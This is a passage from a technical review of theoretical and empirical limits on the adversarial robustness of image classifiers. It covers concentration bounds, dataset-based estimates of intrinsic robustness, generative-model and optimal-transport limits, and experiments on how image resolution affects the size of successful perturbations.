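| Pixels a side | n | λ, VegSeed | λ, Food-30 | λ, ResynthDB | L2 radius, VegSeed | Share of the diagonal |
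|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3,072 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 28 | 50% |
| 48 | 6,912 | 1.34 | 1.17 | 1.66 | 54 | 65% |
| 64 | 12,288 | 1.82 | 1.53 | 2.02 | 84 | 76% |
| 96 | 27,648 | 2.91 | 2.27 | 2.70 | 160 | 96% |

The 32 by 32 images have the same dimension as CIFAR-10. With a λ of 0.80, U is at least exp(2,458), and the bound starts to limit robustness at an L2 budget of √(2,458/π), or about 28. This is 56 times the CIFAR-10 budget and about half of the cube's diagonal.

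Showing that attacks can succeed at that distance doesn't require a theorem. Every point of the cube is within 27.7 of the uniform mid-grey image, since no entry has to change by more than 0.5. An attacker who can move images that far can turn every image of every class into the same grey square, and the classifier can give that square only one label. The same is true at any image size once λ exceeds π/4, or 0.785. All the averages in the table are above this value, although a few individual classes at 32 by 32 are below it (pizza, for example, has a λ of 0.66).

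Most of the localisation comes from the kind of photograph rather than its class. When Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues drew boxes around random samples from the whole VegSeed collection, λ was still 0.43 at 32 pixels a side and 2.31 at 96.

### How far to trust the estimates

Estimating λ from the bounding box tends to give too low a value, because a class may leave most of its box empty. For example, a ball that touches every face of the CIFAR-sized pixel cube has the whole cube as its bounding box, which gives a λ of 0, but its true λ is 3.3.

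Other errors make λ too high, especially for larger images. At 96 pixels a side, a VegSeed class has barely more images than dimensions, so principal component analysis underestimates the spread in the narrowest directions. For independent Gaussian data with the same numbers of images and dimensions, I expect this to add about 0.4 to λ at 96 pixels a side and only 0.03 at 32. Part of the rise from 0.80 to 2.91 may therefore come from this error, though probably not most of it.

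The box also fits the sample better than it fits the class. Even if the directions had been fixed in advance, a new image would on average fall outside the range of the 30,000 earlier ones in 1.8 of the 27,648 directions, so most new images would lie outside the box.

Augmentation is harder to assess. The 300 original photographs of a seed class span at most 299 directions, and all the others come from the alterations. Rotations may make the box wider than the real class, while blurring and resizing may make it too narrow in some directions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe augmentation as a numerical device and do not claim that it samples the true distribution. I would not rely on the second digit of any of these values, or on the exact rate at which λ rises.

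But the conclusion about the budgets does not depend on such precision. In 3,072 dimensions, the bound binds at an L2 budget of 0.5 only if λ is below 0.00073, about a thousandth of the VegSeed estimate. Doubling every side of the box would lower λ by only 0.69, to 0.11, and the bound would then bind only from about 10, still 20 times the budget of 0.5.

### When a robust classifier exists

A vacuous bound leaves open whether a robust classifier exists. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) give one necessary condition for such a classifier to exist and another that is sufficient. They use "concentrated" to mean what we call "localised".

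Their necessary condition concerns data in a ball of radius 1. If some classifier has an error rate of at most δ under L2 attacks of size ε, then at least one class has at least 1 − δ of its images in a set whose volume is at most exp(−nε) times that of the region where the classifier assigns that class's label. The proof takes a class on which the classifier does at least as well as its average. The safe images of this class lie at least ε from the edge of its region. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, trimming a layer of thickness ε from a region removes the smallest share when the region is a ball. Trimming a ball of radius 1 leaves (1 − ε)ⁿ of its volume, which is at most exp(−nε).

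The exponential is less informative than it looks, because Pal and colleagues assume that the data lie farther from the edge of the ball than the attacker can move them. All points at least ε from the edge lie in a ball of radius 1 − ε, which already has at most exp(−nε) of the full ball's volume. Even data spread uniformly over this inner ball would therefore count as localised relative to the full ball, whether or not a robust classifier exists.

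The scale also matters, since an L2 budget of 0.5 is half the radius of this ball but less than 1% of the diagonal of the CIFAR-sized cube. At a fixed L2 budget in the pixel cube, classes can be robust without having exponentially small volume. For example, suppose one class contains the images with an average brightness below 0.491 and the other those with an average above 0.509. Each class fills about 4% of the cube. An L2 change of 0.5 can shift the average by only 0.009, so a threshold of 0.5 on average brightness still separates the classes perfectly under attack.

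The cube inequality gives a necessary condition for robustness. If a classifier assigns at most half of the cube to a class and is safe against perturbations of size up to ε on a share 1 − δ of that class, then that share must fit in a volume of at most Φ(−2.507ε). For ε = 0.5, this is 10.5% of the cube. Photographs easily meet this condition.

Localisation alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same tiny region. Pal and colleagues' sufficient condition therefore also requires the classes to be separated. Suppose each class has a core set that contains at least a share 1 − δ of the class, and at most a share γ of the class lies within 2ε of the other classes' cores. Then some classifier has an error rate of at most δ + γ under attacks of size ε. It assigns each class's label to all points within ε of that class's core, except where these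 zones overlap.

The distance is 2ε because the attacker can move an image by ε and the neighbouring zone extends another ε from its core. No construction can reduce it to ε in general, although Pal and colleagues hope that a different one could. If two images from different classes are 1.5ε apart, the attacker can move both to the midpoint, and no classifier can get both right.

The proof relies on the separation between the cores and never uses their volume. One class can even fill almost the whole space. Pal and colleagues construct an example on the sphere of radius 1, where one class lies within 0.1 of a point P, with a density that rises without limit towards P, and the other is uniform over the rest of the sphere. In 100 dimensions, nearly all of the second class is close to the equator, about 1.57 from P. A classifier with its boundary at distance 0.7 from P is therefore robust to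 changes of up to 0.6 for all of the first class and more than 99% of the second. The sphere theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only the first class, whose U is infinite.

### Measured distances between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the L-infinity distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class. If all classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that chooses the nearest class is perfectly robust up to r, because an attacked image is at most r from its own class and at least r from every other. This guarantee requires the attack budget to be less than half the smallest measured distance.

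| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | Half of it | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the classes) | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 |

All four datasets pass, although SVHN does so only after the removal of three duplicate or very noisy images, and Restricted ImageNet also contains a few such images. (Yang and colleagues compare MNIST with a smaller budget of 0.1. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) uses the customary 0.3, as the table does. Restricted ImageNet would also pass at 4/255, the usual budget for ImageNet.)

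Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, used such distances to derive a limit on accuracy under attack. If two images from different classes are at most 2ε apart, a classifier under attack can get at most one of them right. They took 2,000 training images from each of two classes and matched up as many such pairs as possible, which gives the lowest error that any classifier could have on these images. For cats and horses in CIFAR-10, this error is zero for ε up to 0.2 in the L-infinity norm, more than six times the usual 8/255.

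*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) extends the L2 method to all ten classes and the full training sets. The lowest possible error is still zero at a budget of 2.0 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The best model with certified robustness had 80% error on CIFAR-10 at that budget, so training falls far short of what the distances between images allow.

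But a well-separated sample is weak evidence about the distribution it came from. Among 50,000 random points in a CIFAR-sized cube, the closest two are about 21 apart in L2 and 0.9 apart in L-infinity. If we label these points by whether their average brightness is above or below 0.5, the two classes look far better separated than those in CIFAR-10. Yet this is a version of the running case, where at least 79% of each class is vulnerable at an L2 budget of 0.5.

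The same problem affects classifiers that rely on the nearest training image. On Restricted ImageNet, *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) reports that such a classifier correctly labels only 79% of test images, even without an attack. Images of different classes are far apart, but images of the same class are often farther apart. Yang and colleagues' theorem requires the distance between the true classes, which they acknowledge may be smaller than the distance between the samples.

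Separation distance is not a good guide to the size of training perturbations either. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022), the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from training with perturbations less than a fifth as large as the separation distance would suggest.

A better reason to believe that robust classifiers exist is that small changes do not alter what people see. Pal and colleagues argue that an L2 change of 0.1 is unlikely to turn a picture of a dog into one of a cat. If no change within the budget alters the true label of any natural image, the rule that assigns true labels is a robust classifier. That condition seems to me to hold for the usual L2 and L-infinity budgets, which researchers chose with it in mind, but this is a judgment about perception that no dataset can confirm. Even if the condition holds, a network may not be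 able to learn the rule.

### Adding noise and leaving the surface

Shafahi and colleagues consider the possibility that images lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the cube, like a sheet of paper in a room. Such a surface has no volume, so U is infinite. Adding random noise of up to ε₁ to every entry gives the surface a positive volume. The theorem then applies to the noisy images, with a second perturbation of size ε₂. They also point out that some attacks already leave the surface by starting with a small random step away from the original image.

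The reply makes U finite but still far too large. For example, a class might fill the whole CIFAR-sized cube except that one entry is always exactly 0.5. Noise of up to 8/255 spreads that entry over 6.3% of the scale, so U is 16. This already exceeds the limit of 9.5 for an L2 budget of 0.5, although only one of the 3,072 dimensions is missing. At the ImageNet budget of 3.0, with noise of up to 4/255, the bound still works with nine fixed entries out of 150,528 but not with ten. Real images presumably lie on surfaces that lack thousands of dimensions.

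More noise would lower U further, but the noise is also part of the attack. On CIFAR-10, random noise of up to 8/255 per entry has an L2 length of about 1.0, twice the usual L2 budget of 0.5, even before the second perturbation. If we know only that the images contain added noise, the bound binds at 0.5 only when the noise covers more than 99.9% of the brightness scale, which destroys the picture.

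Noise could also limit robustness by making the classes overlap. In *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019), Pydi and Jog placed Gaussian noise around images from two classes and computed the lowest possible error under attack. The overlap grows with the noise, but it matters only when the noise is large. For two images 4 apart in L2, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 per entry, the lowest possible error rate without an attack is Φ(−20), which is practically zero.

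An attack can leave the surface where natural images lie, so the thinness of that surface does not by itself protect a classifier. A network that has learned only how to label natural images may behave arbitrarily a short distance away from them, and an attacker can exploit this. But the concentration theorems are about every classifier, and the ones that Pal and colleagues and Yang and colleagues construct assign labels throughout the surrounding space. If the classes are far enough apart, these classifiers also withstand attacks that leave the surface.

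## Estimating the limit directly from image datasets

The density bound fails for photographs because their classes fill so little of the cube, but there could still be a limit on robustness that this bound is too crude to detect. Researchers have looked for one by estimating the concentration function from the images themselves. For CIFAR-10 with L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255, the best estimate comes from a set that contains 5.2% of the images, and expanding the set by 8/255 raises that share to only 6.3%. A classifier that erred on exactly this set would lose about one percentage point of accuracy to attacks, whereas trained classifiers lose 20 or more.

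### How the estimate works

The concentration function is a minimum over all sets, so calculating it exactly would require knowing the full distribution of images and checking every possible set. Mahloujifar and colleagues replaced the distribution with a sample and checked only sets of a simple shape.

The procedure starts with a family of sets, such as all unions of five balls. It searches the sets that contain at least a fraction α of the training images for the one whose ε-expansion contains the fewest training images. It then counts how many held-out images, which the search did not use, lie in the chosen set and in its expansion. Suppose that 520 of 10,000 held-out images lie in the set and 630 lie in its expansion. A classifier that is wrong on exactly this set has an error rate of 5.2% without an attack and 6.3% under attack.

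The expansion of any particular set is at least as large as the minimum over all sets, so the search gives an upper estimate of the concentration function. The cube formulas give a lower bound, which is the share of inputs certain to be vulnerable. The true value is also at least α, because expansion never shrinks a set. If the search finds a set that hardly grows, the true value must lie in the narrow gap between α and the estimate.

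Prescott and colleagues divide the difference between the estimate and the truth into three errors. Modelling error arises when the family does not contain the best set, and optimisation error arises when the search misses the best set in the family. Both make the estimate too high. Sampling error comes from using a finite number of images. It usually makes the estimate too low on the training images, because the search selects sets that happen to suit those images.

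Held-out images correct for this. With 30,000 of them, a measured share of 6.3% has a standard error of 0.14 percentage points, whatever the input dimension n. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker. Prescott and colleagues prove that half-spaces need a sample of order n log n/δ² to keep the sampling error below δ. For CIFAR-10 and δ = 0.01, this expression is about 250 million, far more than the dataset's 60,000 images.

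A richer family of sets reduces the modelling error but increases the sampling error. To limit the sampling error, both the sets and their expansions have to be simple. Mahloujifar and colleagues also tried sets defined by neural networks, but the results on training and held-out images differed widely.

### Boxes and balls

For L-infinity, Mahloujifar and colleagues used boxes (hyperrectangles). They reasoned that a good error set should stay away from dense clusters of images, because a set near them would quickly include them when expanded. They therefore covered the clusters with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error set.

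To find the clusters, the method ranks the training images by the L1 distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, keeps those in the densest regions and groups them with a standard clustering algorithm. A binary search then adjusts how many images to keep until the error set contains the required share of images. An image is safe if it lies inside a box, more than ε from every face of the box.

With 40 boxes on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the error set held 5.9% of the held-out images and its expansion held 18.1%. On the training images the expansion held only 13.7%, so the sampling error was considerable. (Mahloujifar and colleagues also picked the number of boxes by its result on the held-out images, which flatters that result slightly.)

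The L2 search used balls centred on training images and added them one at a time, placing each where its expansion would cover the fewest new images. Five balls that held 5.1% of CIFAR-10 covered 5.8% when expanded by a budget of 0.49, close to the customary 0.5.

They also proved that such estimates converge to the true concentration function if the number of shapes and the number of images grow together at suitable rates. But the proof assumes the search finds the best set every time, which neither clustering nor one-at-a-time placement guarantees. The 18.1% estimate could therefore be far above the true value, and later work found that it is.

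### Half-spaces

Prescott and colleagues searched half-spaces instead, guided by their theorem for Gaussian data. Expanding a half-space in any Lp norm with p ≥ 1 produces another half-space, and a simple formula gives its position, so only the search requires approximation.

A half-space grows slowly in L-infinity if the images vary a lot in the direction of its weights and the sum of the absolute weights is small. The search starts from the principal components, which have high variance, then raises the entries of each component to various powers and rescales the result. A higher power concentrates the weight on fewer entries, which makes the absolute sum smaller relative to the vector's length. For each candidate, the method places the boundary so that a share α of the images lies beyond it, then keeps the candidate that expands least.

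On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the half-space grew from 5.2% to 6.3% of the held-out images. On MNIST at 0.3, it grew from 1.25% to 1.75%.

Prescott and colleagues tested the method on 30,000 random points from a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions, where the true answer is known. With a budget of 1, a set that holds half of the distribution must grow to at least 84.13%, and their half-space grew to 84.18%. Starting from 5%, the true minimum is 26.0%, and they measured 26.4% for a half-space that held slightly more than 5%. The box method gave 89.8% starting from 5%, and every set it found starting from half expanded to cover all the points.

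This is a good test of the search and the sampling, but not of the modelling error, because half-spaces are the best possible sets for a Gaussian. For photographs, some other shape may well do better and lower the estimate further, though at 8/255 the estimate can fall by only about one more percentage point.

The table compares the estimates with the earlier sections' cube formula, which assumes data spread uniformly over the cube. Mahloujifar and colleagues obtained the L2 half-spaces by applying the method that Gilmer and colleagues had used on MNIST.

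| Norm | Dataset and budget | Boxes or balls | Half-spaces | Minimum for uniform data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | MNIST, 0.3 | 1.2% to 7.2% | 1.25% to 1.75% | 1% to 5.8% |
| L-infinity | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5.9% to 18.1% | 5.2% to 6.3% | 5% to 5.9% |
| L-infinity | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5.3% to 28.8% | 5.2% to 7.3% | 5% to 6.8% |
| L2 | MNIST, 1.58 | 1.1% to 2.2% | 1.2% to 3.9% | 1% to 95% |
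| L2 | CIFAR-10, 0.49 | 5.1% to 5.8% | 5.3% to 5.9% | 5% to 34% |
| L2 | CIFAR-10, 0.98 | 5.1% to 6.6% | 5.3% to 6.5% | 5% to 79% |

In L-infinity, using real CIFAR-10 images instead of uniform data changes the bound little, because the formula for uniform data was already very weak. The difference is much larger in L2. If MNIST digits filled the cube evenly, an attacker with a budget of 1.58 could reach an error from 95% of them. For real digits, there is an error set that the same attacker could reach from only 2.2% of them.

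### What trained classifiers lose

In 2019, Mahloujifar and colleagues compared their estimates with an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier by Aleksander Madry and colleagues. Attacks at 8/255 raised the classifier's error rate from 12.7% to 53.0%, while an error set of similar size made with boxes grew only to 29.2%. For MNIST at 0.3, the corresponding figures were 10.7% for the trained classifier and 8.3% for the boxes, from which Mahloujifar and colleagues inferred that the MNIST classifier was already close to the limit. The half-space estimate is only 1.75%, however, so the classifier was not close to the limit.

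Trained classifiers have improved since. The best CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard in 2021 kept 66% accuracy at 8/255, with an error rate of about 8% on unaltered images. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% in 2024, with an error rate of about 6%. Attacks still lower that model's accuracy by about 20 percentage points. According to the half-space estimate, concentration does not force a classifier with a similar error rate to lose much more than one point.

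Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated that people would label only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because some attacks change what an image appears to show. If so, perturbations within the 8/255 budget do not always preserve the true label, and part of the loss in accuracy is unavoidable for a reason unrelated to concentration.

The best ImageNet models kept roughly 60% accuracy at 4/255 by 2024, but the comparison is incomplete because neither group measured concentration on ImageNet photographs.

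Using the concentration function also means assuming that a good enough classifier makes no mistakes in the space between natural images, where real networks may behave arbitrarily. These mistakes do not affect test accuracy, but they give an attacker more targets.

### Errors that a classifier would really make

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object that the least-expanding error set may not resemble the errors of a learned classifier. The concentration function depends only on the distribution of the images, so shuffling all the labels would leave it unchanged, even though the task might then be impossible to learn.

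Their example has two Gaussian clusters, and a point's label depends on which side of the midpoint between them it is on. They prove that the least-expanding error set in L2 is a half-space at the far end of one cluster. A classifier with these errors would mislabel the points that most clearly belong to one class, those farthest from the other, and label every borderline point correctly.

Suppose the cluster centres are four standard deviations apart and the attacker's budget is half a standard deviation. An error set made up of the 1% of points at the far end grows to 3.0%. If the errors are instead the 1% of points nearest the midpoint, which is closer to what one would expect from a learned classifier, they grow to 7.5%.

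To exclude such unrealistic error sets, Zhang and Evans require them to contain images that people find hard to label. They use CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which many people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The label uncertainty of an image is

1 − (share of people who chose the official label) + (share who chose the most popular other label).

If an image's official label is "cat", and 70% of people call it a cat and 20% call it a dog, its uncertainty is 0.5. The uncertainty is 0 when everyone agrees with the official label, 1 when another label is equally popular, and 2 when everyone agrees on a different label. It averages below 0.1 over all test images, and between 0.17 and 0.23 over the images that leading robust classifiers get wrong.

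Zhang and Evans therefore searched for the least-expanding set with an average uncertainty of at least 0.17. They used unions of balls for L2 and unions of cubes for L-infinity. They searched on half of the 10,000 images and checked the result on the other half. The table gives the resulting robust accuracies on the held-out half for error sets of about 5%.

| Norm | Budget | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
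|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 4/255 | 93.9% | 92.6% |
| L-infinity | 8/255 | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| L-infinity | 16/255 | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| L2 | 0.5 | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| L2 | 1.0 | 92.2% | 87.8% |
| L2 | 1.5 | 91.8% | 82.9% |

At the usual budgets of 8/255 and 0.5, the constraint lowers the estimated limit by less than two points. For L-infinity, that is not much more than the variation between repeated runs. The effect is larger for classifiers that make more errors. At an error rate of 8% and a budget of 8/255, Zhang and Evans put the limit at about 82% with the constraint and 90% without it. The best model at the time had about this error rate and kept 66% accuracy under attack. Concentration alone could account for about two of the 26 points it lost, and concentration together with the label constraint could account for about ten.

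Zhang and Evans describe 82% as the maximum robustness one can hope for. That is too strong, because their search finds only one set, and a better search might find one that meets the constraint and expands less. The true limit for such classifiers is therefore about 82% or higher.

The objection is sound, but the constraint captures only part of it. An error set can reach an average uncertainty of 0.17 by including a few very ambiguous images among many easy ones, and a network might still never learn such a set. The threshold also comes from the errors of existing classifiers, so the limit may not apply to a future classifier with different errors.

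Zhang and Evans suggest that ambiguous images may explain adversarial vulnerability better than concentration does, but in one of their own experiments such images account for only a small part of it. When they let a robust CIFAR-10 classifier decline to answer on the 2% of test images with an uncertainty above 0.7, its accuracy under attack at 8/255 rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. These figures imply that the classifier had withstood attack on only about 15% of the ambiguous images, so these images are unusually vulnerable. But the classifier still failed on about 40% of the rest.

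### Limits from generative models

Researchers can use a generative model to apply the Gaussian inequality to images without measuring a density or searching for sets. The model turns a vector of random Gaussian numbers, called the latent vector, into an image. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that the model is smooth, meaning that, for some constant L, moving the latent vector by a distance t changes the image by at most L × t.

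Any classifier of images also divides the latent space into regions. By the Gaussian inequality, most latent vectors are close to the boundary of their region, and smoothness makes the corresponding images close to an image with another label. If no class has more than half of the probability, the share of images that an attacker can push into another class is at least

1 − √(π/2) × exp(−(ε/L)²/2).

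For two equally likely classes, the exact version of the bound is 1 − 2Φ(−ε/L). The running case has the same formula with 1/L = 2.507, because its map from the Gaussian to the cube is a smooth generator with L = 0.399. Like the guarantee from volume, this bound applies even to perfect classifiers.

Fawzi and colleagues trained image generators with 100 latent dimensions and estimated their smoothness. On CIFAR-10, the bound guarantees that an attacker can change the label of 25% of generated images with a perturbation of at most a tenth of the typical image's L2 norm. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, that is about 3, or about 1.4 if the norm is measured from mid-grey. Both are well above the usual L2 budget of 0.5. For SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the corresponding limit is 36% of the typical norm.

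An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier was vulnerable at a fiftieth of the guaranteed distance. When the attacker may use only images that the generator can produce, the guaranteed distance is about 12 times the measured one, and in the latent space it is between four and five times. Most of the bound's looseness therefore seems to come from the smoothness step, as Fawzi and colleagues also suspect.

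They also prove that restricting the attacker to generated images changes the best achievable robustness by at most a factor of two. A defender can replace each input with the nearest generated image before classifying it. If an attacker moves a generated image by r, the replacement is at most r from the altered input and so at most 2r from the original. The attack can succeed only if a generated image with a different label lies within 2r.

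The main weakness is that the generator only approximates the real distribution. If real images differ from generated ones by an average distance of δ under the best pairing, the limit on average robustness rises by δ, so a poor generator makes the limit useless. Fawzi and colleagues also conclude that if people are hard to fool with small changes, natural images cannot come from a very smooth generator with many latent dimensions.

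A single generator also has to produce all classes from one connected latent space, so its output must change quickly between classes. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by using a separate generator for each class. On MNIST, the estimated L fell from 27 for a single generator to about 8 to 10 for the digits 0 to 4. Separate generators leave the classes unconnected, so the bound has to depend on the classifier's errors. If the error rate is α in each class, the share vulnerable to attack is at least about Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/L).

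They also generated images for ten ImageNet classes, shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels, and trained robust classifiers on them. The limits below assume an error rate of 15%, and setting L to about 15 reproduces all three.

| L2 budget | Limit on accuracy under attack | Best trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.5% | 68.5% |
| 2 | 81.8% | 49.1% |
| 3 | 80.0% | 27.8% |

These limits are not strictly valid, because the method underestimates L. It compares each latent vector with 2,000 random neighbours and takes the steepest change, but in 120 dimensions a random neighbour rarely lies in the steepest direction. If the generator were steep in only one direction, the estimate could be about a third of the true L. Tripling L would raise the limit at a budget of 3 from 80.0% to about 83.5%, so correcting the error would widen the gap between the limit and the trained classifiers.

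Zhang and colleagues also attacked their classifiers using only images from the generators. Accuracy was much higher than under ordinary attacks and, on the ImageNet classes, close to the theoretical limit. In principle, a classifier could achieve this accuracy against all attacks by giving the right answer on every image outside the generators' range. However, searching for adversarial examples through a generator is difficult, and the classifiers looked more robust than they were wherever the search missed one.

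### Limits from optimal transport

Optimal transport pairs images of different classes that an attacker could make indistinguishable. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that, for two equally likely classes, the lowest possible error under attack is exactly half of the largest share of each class that can be paired. If 10% of the cats can be paired with 10% of the horses, any classifier will mislabel at least 5% of the images under attack.

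For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the lowest possible error was still zero at an L2 budget of 2.0. But even with only two of the classes, robust training stopped converging once the budget exceeded 1.5. On MNIST, it stopped converging above 3.8.

The small expansion of a half-space is stronger evidence of low unavoidable error than the optimal transport estimate of zero, because distances within a sample tend to understate that error. The half-space method tends to overstate it, apart from a small sampling error that can be measured on held-out images. If the half-space estimate is low, more data and a better search are unlikely to raise it much.

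For Gaussian classes, optimal transport gives the lowest possible error exactly, without sampled data. Suppose two classes have means μ and −μ and standard deviation 1 in every entry. An L-infinity attacker can move every entry of both means towards zero by up to ε, which reduces entries of absolute value ε or less to zero. The lowest possible error is then Φ(−r), where r is the Euclidean length of what remains of μ.

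If μ is 0.055 in each of 3,072 entries, as it is for the weak entries of the toy problem in the L-infinity section, then r is 3.05 without an attack and the lowest possible error is 0.1%. An attack budget of 0.0275 halves r and raises that error to 6.4%. At a budget of 0.055, no classifier can do better than guessing.

Dohmatob used the transport limits mentioned earlier to suggest ordinary training on data that an attack has already altered, instead of adversarial training on ordinary data.

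### The missing L0 estimate

None of these papers estimates the limit for L0. Mahloujifar and colleagues cover L-infinity and L2, as do Zhang and Evans. Prescott and colleagues tested their method only in L-infinity, and the experiments with generative models use L2.

The half-space method could probably be adapted to L0. To find the L0 distance from an image to a half-space, a program would compute how far changing each entry to 0 or 1 could shift the weighted sum, then count how many of the largest shifts are needed to reach the boundary. The expansion would no longer be a half-space, so the sample-size theorem would not apply, but one could still check the result on held-out images. Good half-spaces would probably differ from those for L-infinity by spreading the weight over many entries, so that no single change shifts the sum much.

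Optimal transport would be less informative for photographs. An attacker who can change k entries of an image can make two images identical only if they differ in at most 2k entries, and two unrelated CIFAR-10 photographs differ in nearly all 3,072. The lowest possible error on a sample would therefore be close to zero at every budget in use. It might be more informative for MNIST, because a typical digit has only about 150 entries that are not black, so two digits usually differ in fewer than 300. A budget of 100 entries is enough to make any pair that differs in 200 or fewer identical.

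## Testing the dimension prediction by changing image resolution

A photograph 400 pixels on a side has 39 times as many entries as the same photograph at 64. The theory makes two incompatible predictions about how this affects an attacker. If the density bound U stays the same, the L2 radius in the pixel cube does not depend on n, so the mean squared error of the attack (the squared L2 size divided by n) falls like 1/n. But if the larger picture is only an enlarged copy of the small one, the attacker has to enlarge the perturbation too, so the L2 radius grows in proportion to the side of the picture and the mean squared error stays the same.

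The table shows how the perturbation needed changes when the sides of an image grow by a factor of b, and n therefore grows by a factor of b². In the last row, the scaling comes from the classifier, a network with random weights, and not from the data. Its derivation comes after the experiments.

| Assumption | L0 count | L2 radius | L-infinity radius | Mean squared error (L2 attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
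| Fixed U | grows like b | constant | constant | falls like 1/b² |
| Pure enlargement | grows like b² | grows like b | constant | constant |
| Random network | grows roughly like b | constant | falls like 1/b | falls like 1/b² |

### Enlarged MNIST

Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. They proved that every classifier of the original digits is vulnerable on at least a share p of some class at an L2 budget of ε if and only if every classifier of the enlarged digits is vulnerable on at least the same share at a budget of bε. The limit for digits at 56 pixels a side is therefore exactly twice the limit at 28.

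The proof turns a classifier for one size into a classifier for the other. A classifier for large images can also classify small ones once they are enlarged. An attack of L2 size ε on the small image becomes an attack of size bε on the large one, because every changed entry now appears b² times. By assumption, some attack of size ε succeeds against the resulting small-image classifier, so its enlarged version succeeds against the large-image classifier. In the other direction, a small-image classifier can classify large images once each block is averaged into a single entry. Averaging divides the L2 size of any change by at least b, so a change of size bε to the large image becomes a change of size at most ε to the small one.

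The same two steps work in L-infinity without the factor b. In L0, the averaging step fails because changing one pixel in a block is enough to change its average, although Shafahi and colleagues write that an analogous result holds. Taking the median of each block instead mostly fixes this, because the attacker then has to change at least half of the block's pixels. The L0 limit therefore grows by a factor of between b²/2 and b².

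Shafahi and colleagues explain their result by saying that U grows at exactly the rate needed to cancel the effect of dimension. This can only be meant informally, because the enlarged digits lie in a flat 784-dimensional slice of the larger cube, which makes U infinite. The proof does not use U.

They also trained networks on digits 28, 56 and 112 pixels a side, changing only the fully connected layer to fit the input. After ordinary training, the networks for enlarged digits were far easier to attack in L2 than the network for the original digits, although their theoretical limits are two and four times as large. After adversarial training, the curve of vulnerability against allowed perturbation size was twice as wide at 56 pixels as at 28, and twice as wide again at 112. The extra vulnerability of the ordinary networks therefore came from their training.

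Shafahi and colleagues suspect that the adversarially trained networks are close to the fundamental limit, because the curves double in width and vulnerability rises suddenly at a threshold. This is weak evidence, since a mediocre classifier that works on block averages would show the same doubling however far it was from the limit. The estimates from MNIST images in the previous section also suggest room for improvement.

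Another experiment compares different kinds of image at nearly the same dimension. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries and a 56-by-56 digit image has 3,136, and both datasets have ten classes. The CIFAR-10 networks were much more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute at least part of the difference to a lower U, because photographs vary more than digits do. The comparison is good evidence that dimension did not cause the difference, but it does not establish that U did, because digits are also easier to learn and their classes are farther apart in L-infinity. According to the estimates in the previous section, concentration also forces a CIFAR-10 classifier to lose very little accuracy.

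### Photographs at four resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues started with high-resolution pictures and shrank them to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, so that the larger versions would show finer detail, which copying pixels can't add. They used the three collections from their volume estimates: vegetable seeds (VegSeed), dishes (Food-30) and AI-generated images (ResynthDB).

They tested four architectures. Three were convolutional networks (MobileNet, EfficientNet and ResNet50), and the fourth was a small classifier on top of CLIP, a large pretrained image encoder whose weights they left unchanged. They made four versions of each architecture: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, one that compressed its input as a JPEG and one that removed noise from its input. With three datasets and four image sizes, this made 192 networks.

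The attack moved each correctly classified image in small steps until its label changed. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues recorded the mean squared error at which 90% of these images had changed label. For the most robust of the 16 models at each image size, this error fell as the images grew in all three collections. The table shows their results converted to L2 radii.

| Dataset | 64 pixels | 128 | 256 | 400 | Fall in error, 64 to 400 | Growth in L2 radius |
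|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-30 | 1.97 | 2.71 | 4.12 | 5.22 | 5.6-fold | 2.65-fold |
| VegSeed | 2.86 | 2.22 | 3.80 | 4.55 | 15-fold | 1.6-fold |
| ResynthDB | 0.93 | 1.36 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 23-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Prediction for fixed U | | | | | 39-fold | none |
| Prediction for pure enlargement | | | | | none | 6.25-fold |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the dimension rises. This is true per entry, but the total L2 change the attacker needs went up. On Food-30, it went up by factors of 1.2 to 2.8 across the 16 models, all between the two predictions.

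On ResynthDB, by contrast, the error fell by clearly more than 39-fold for seven of the 16 models, so the L2 radius itself shrank. For the adversarially trained MobileNet, for example, the radius fell from 0.93 to 0.32. Neither prediction accounts for this decrease. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect is stronger when a classifier has to rely on weak cues, as it does when telling AI generators apart.

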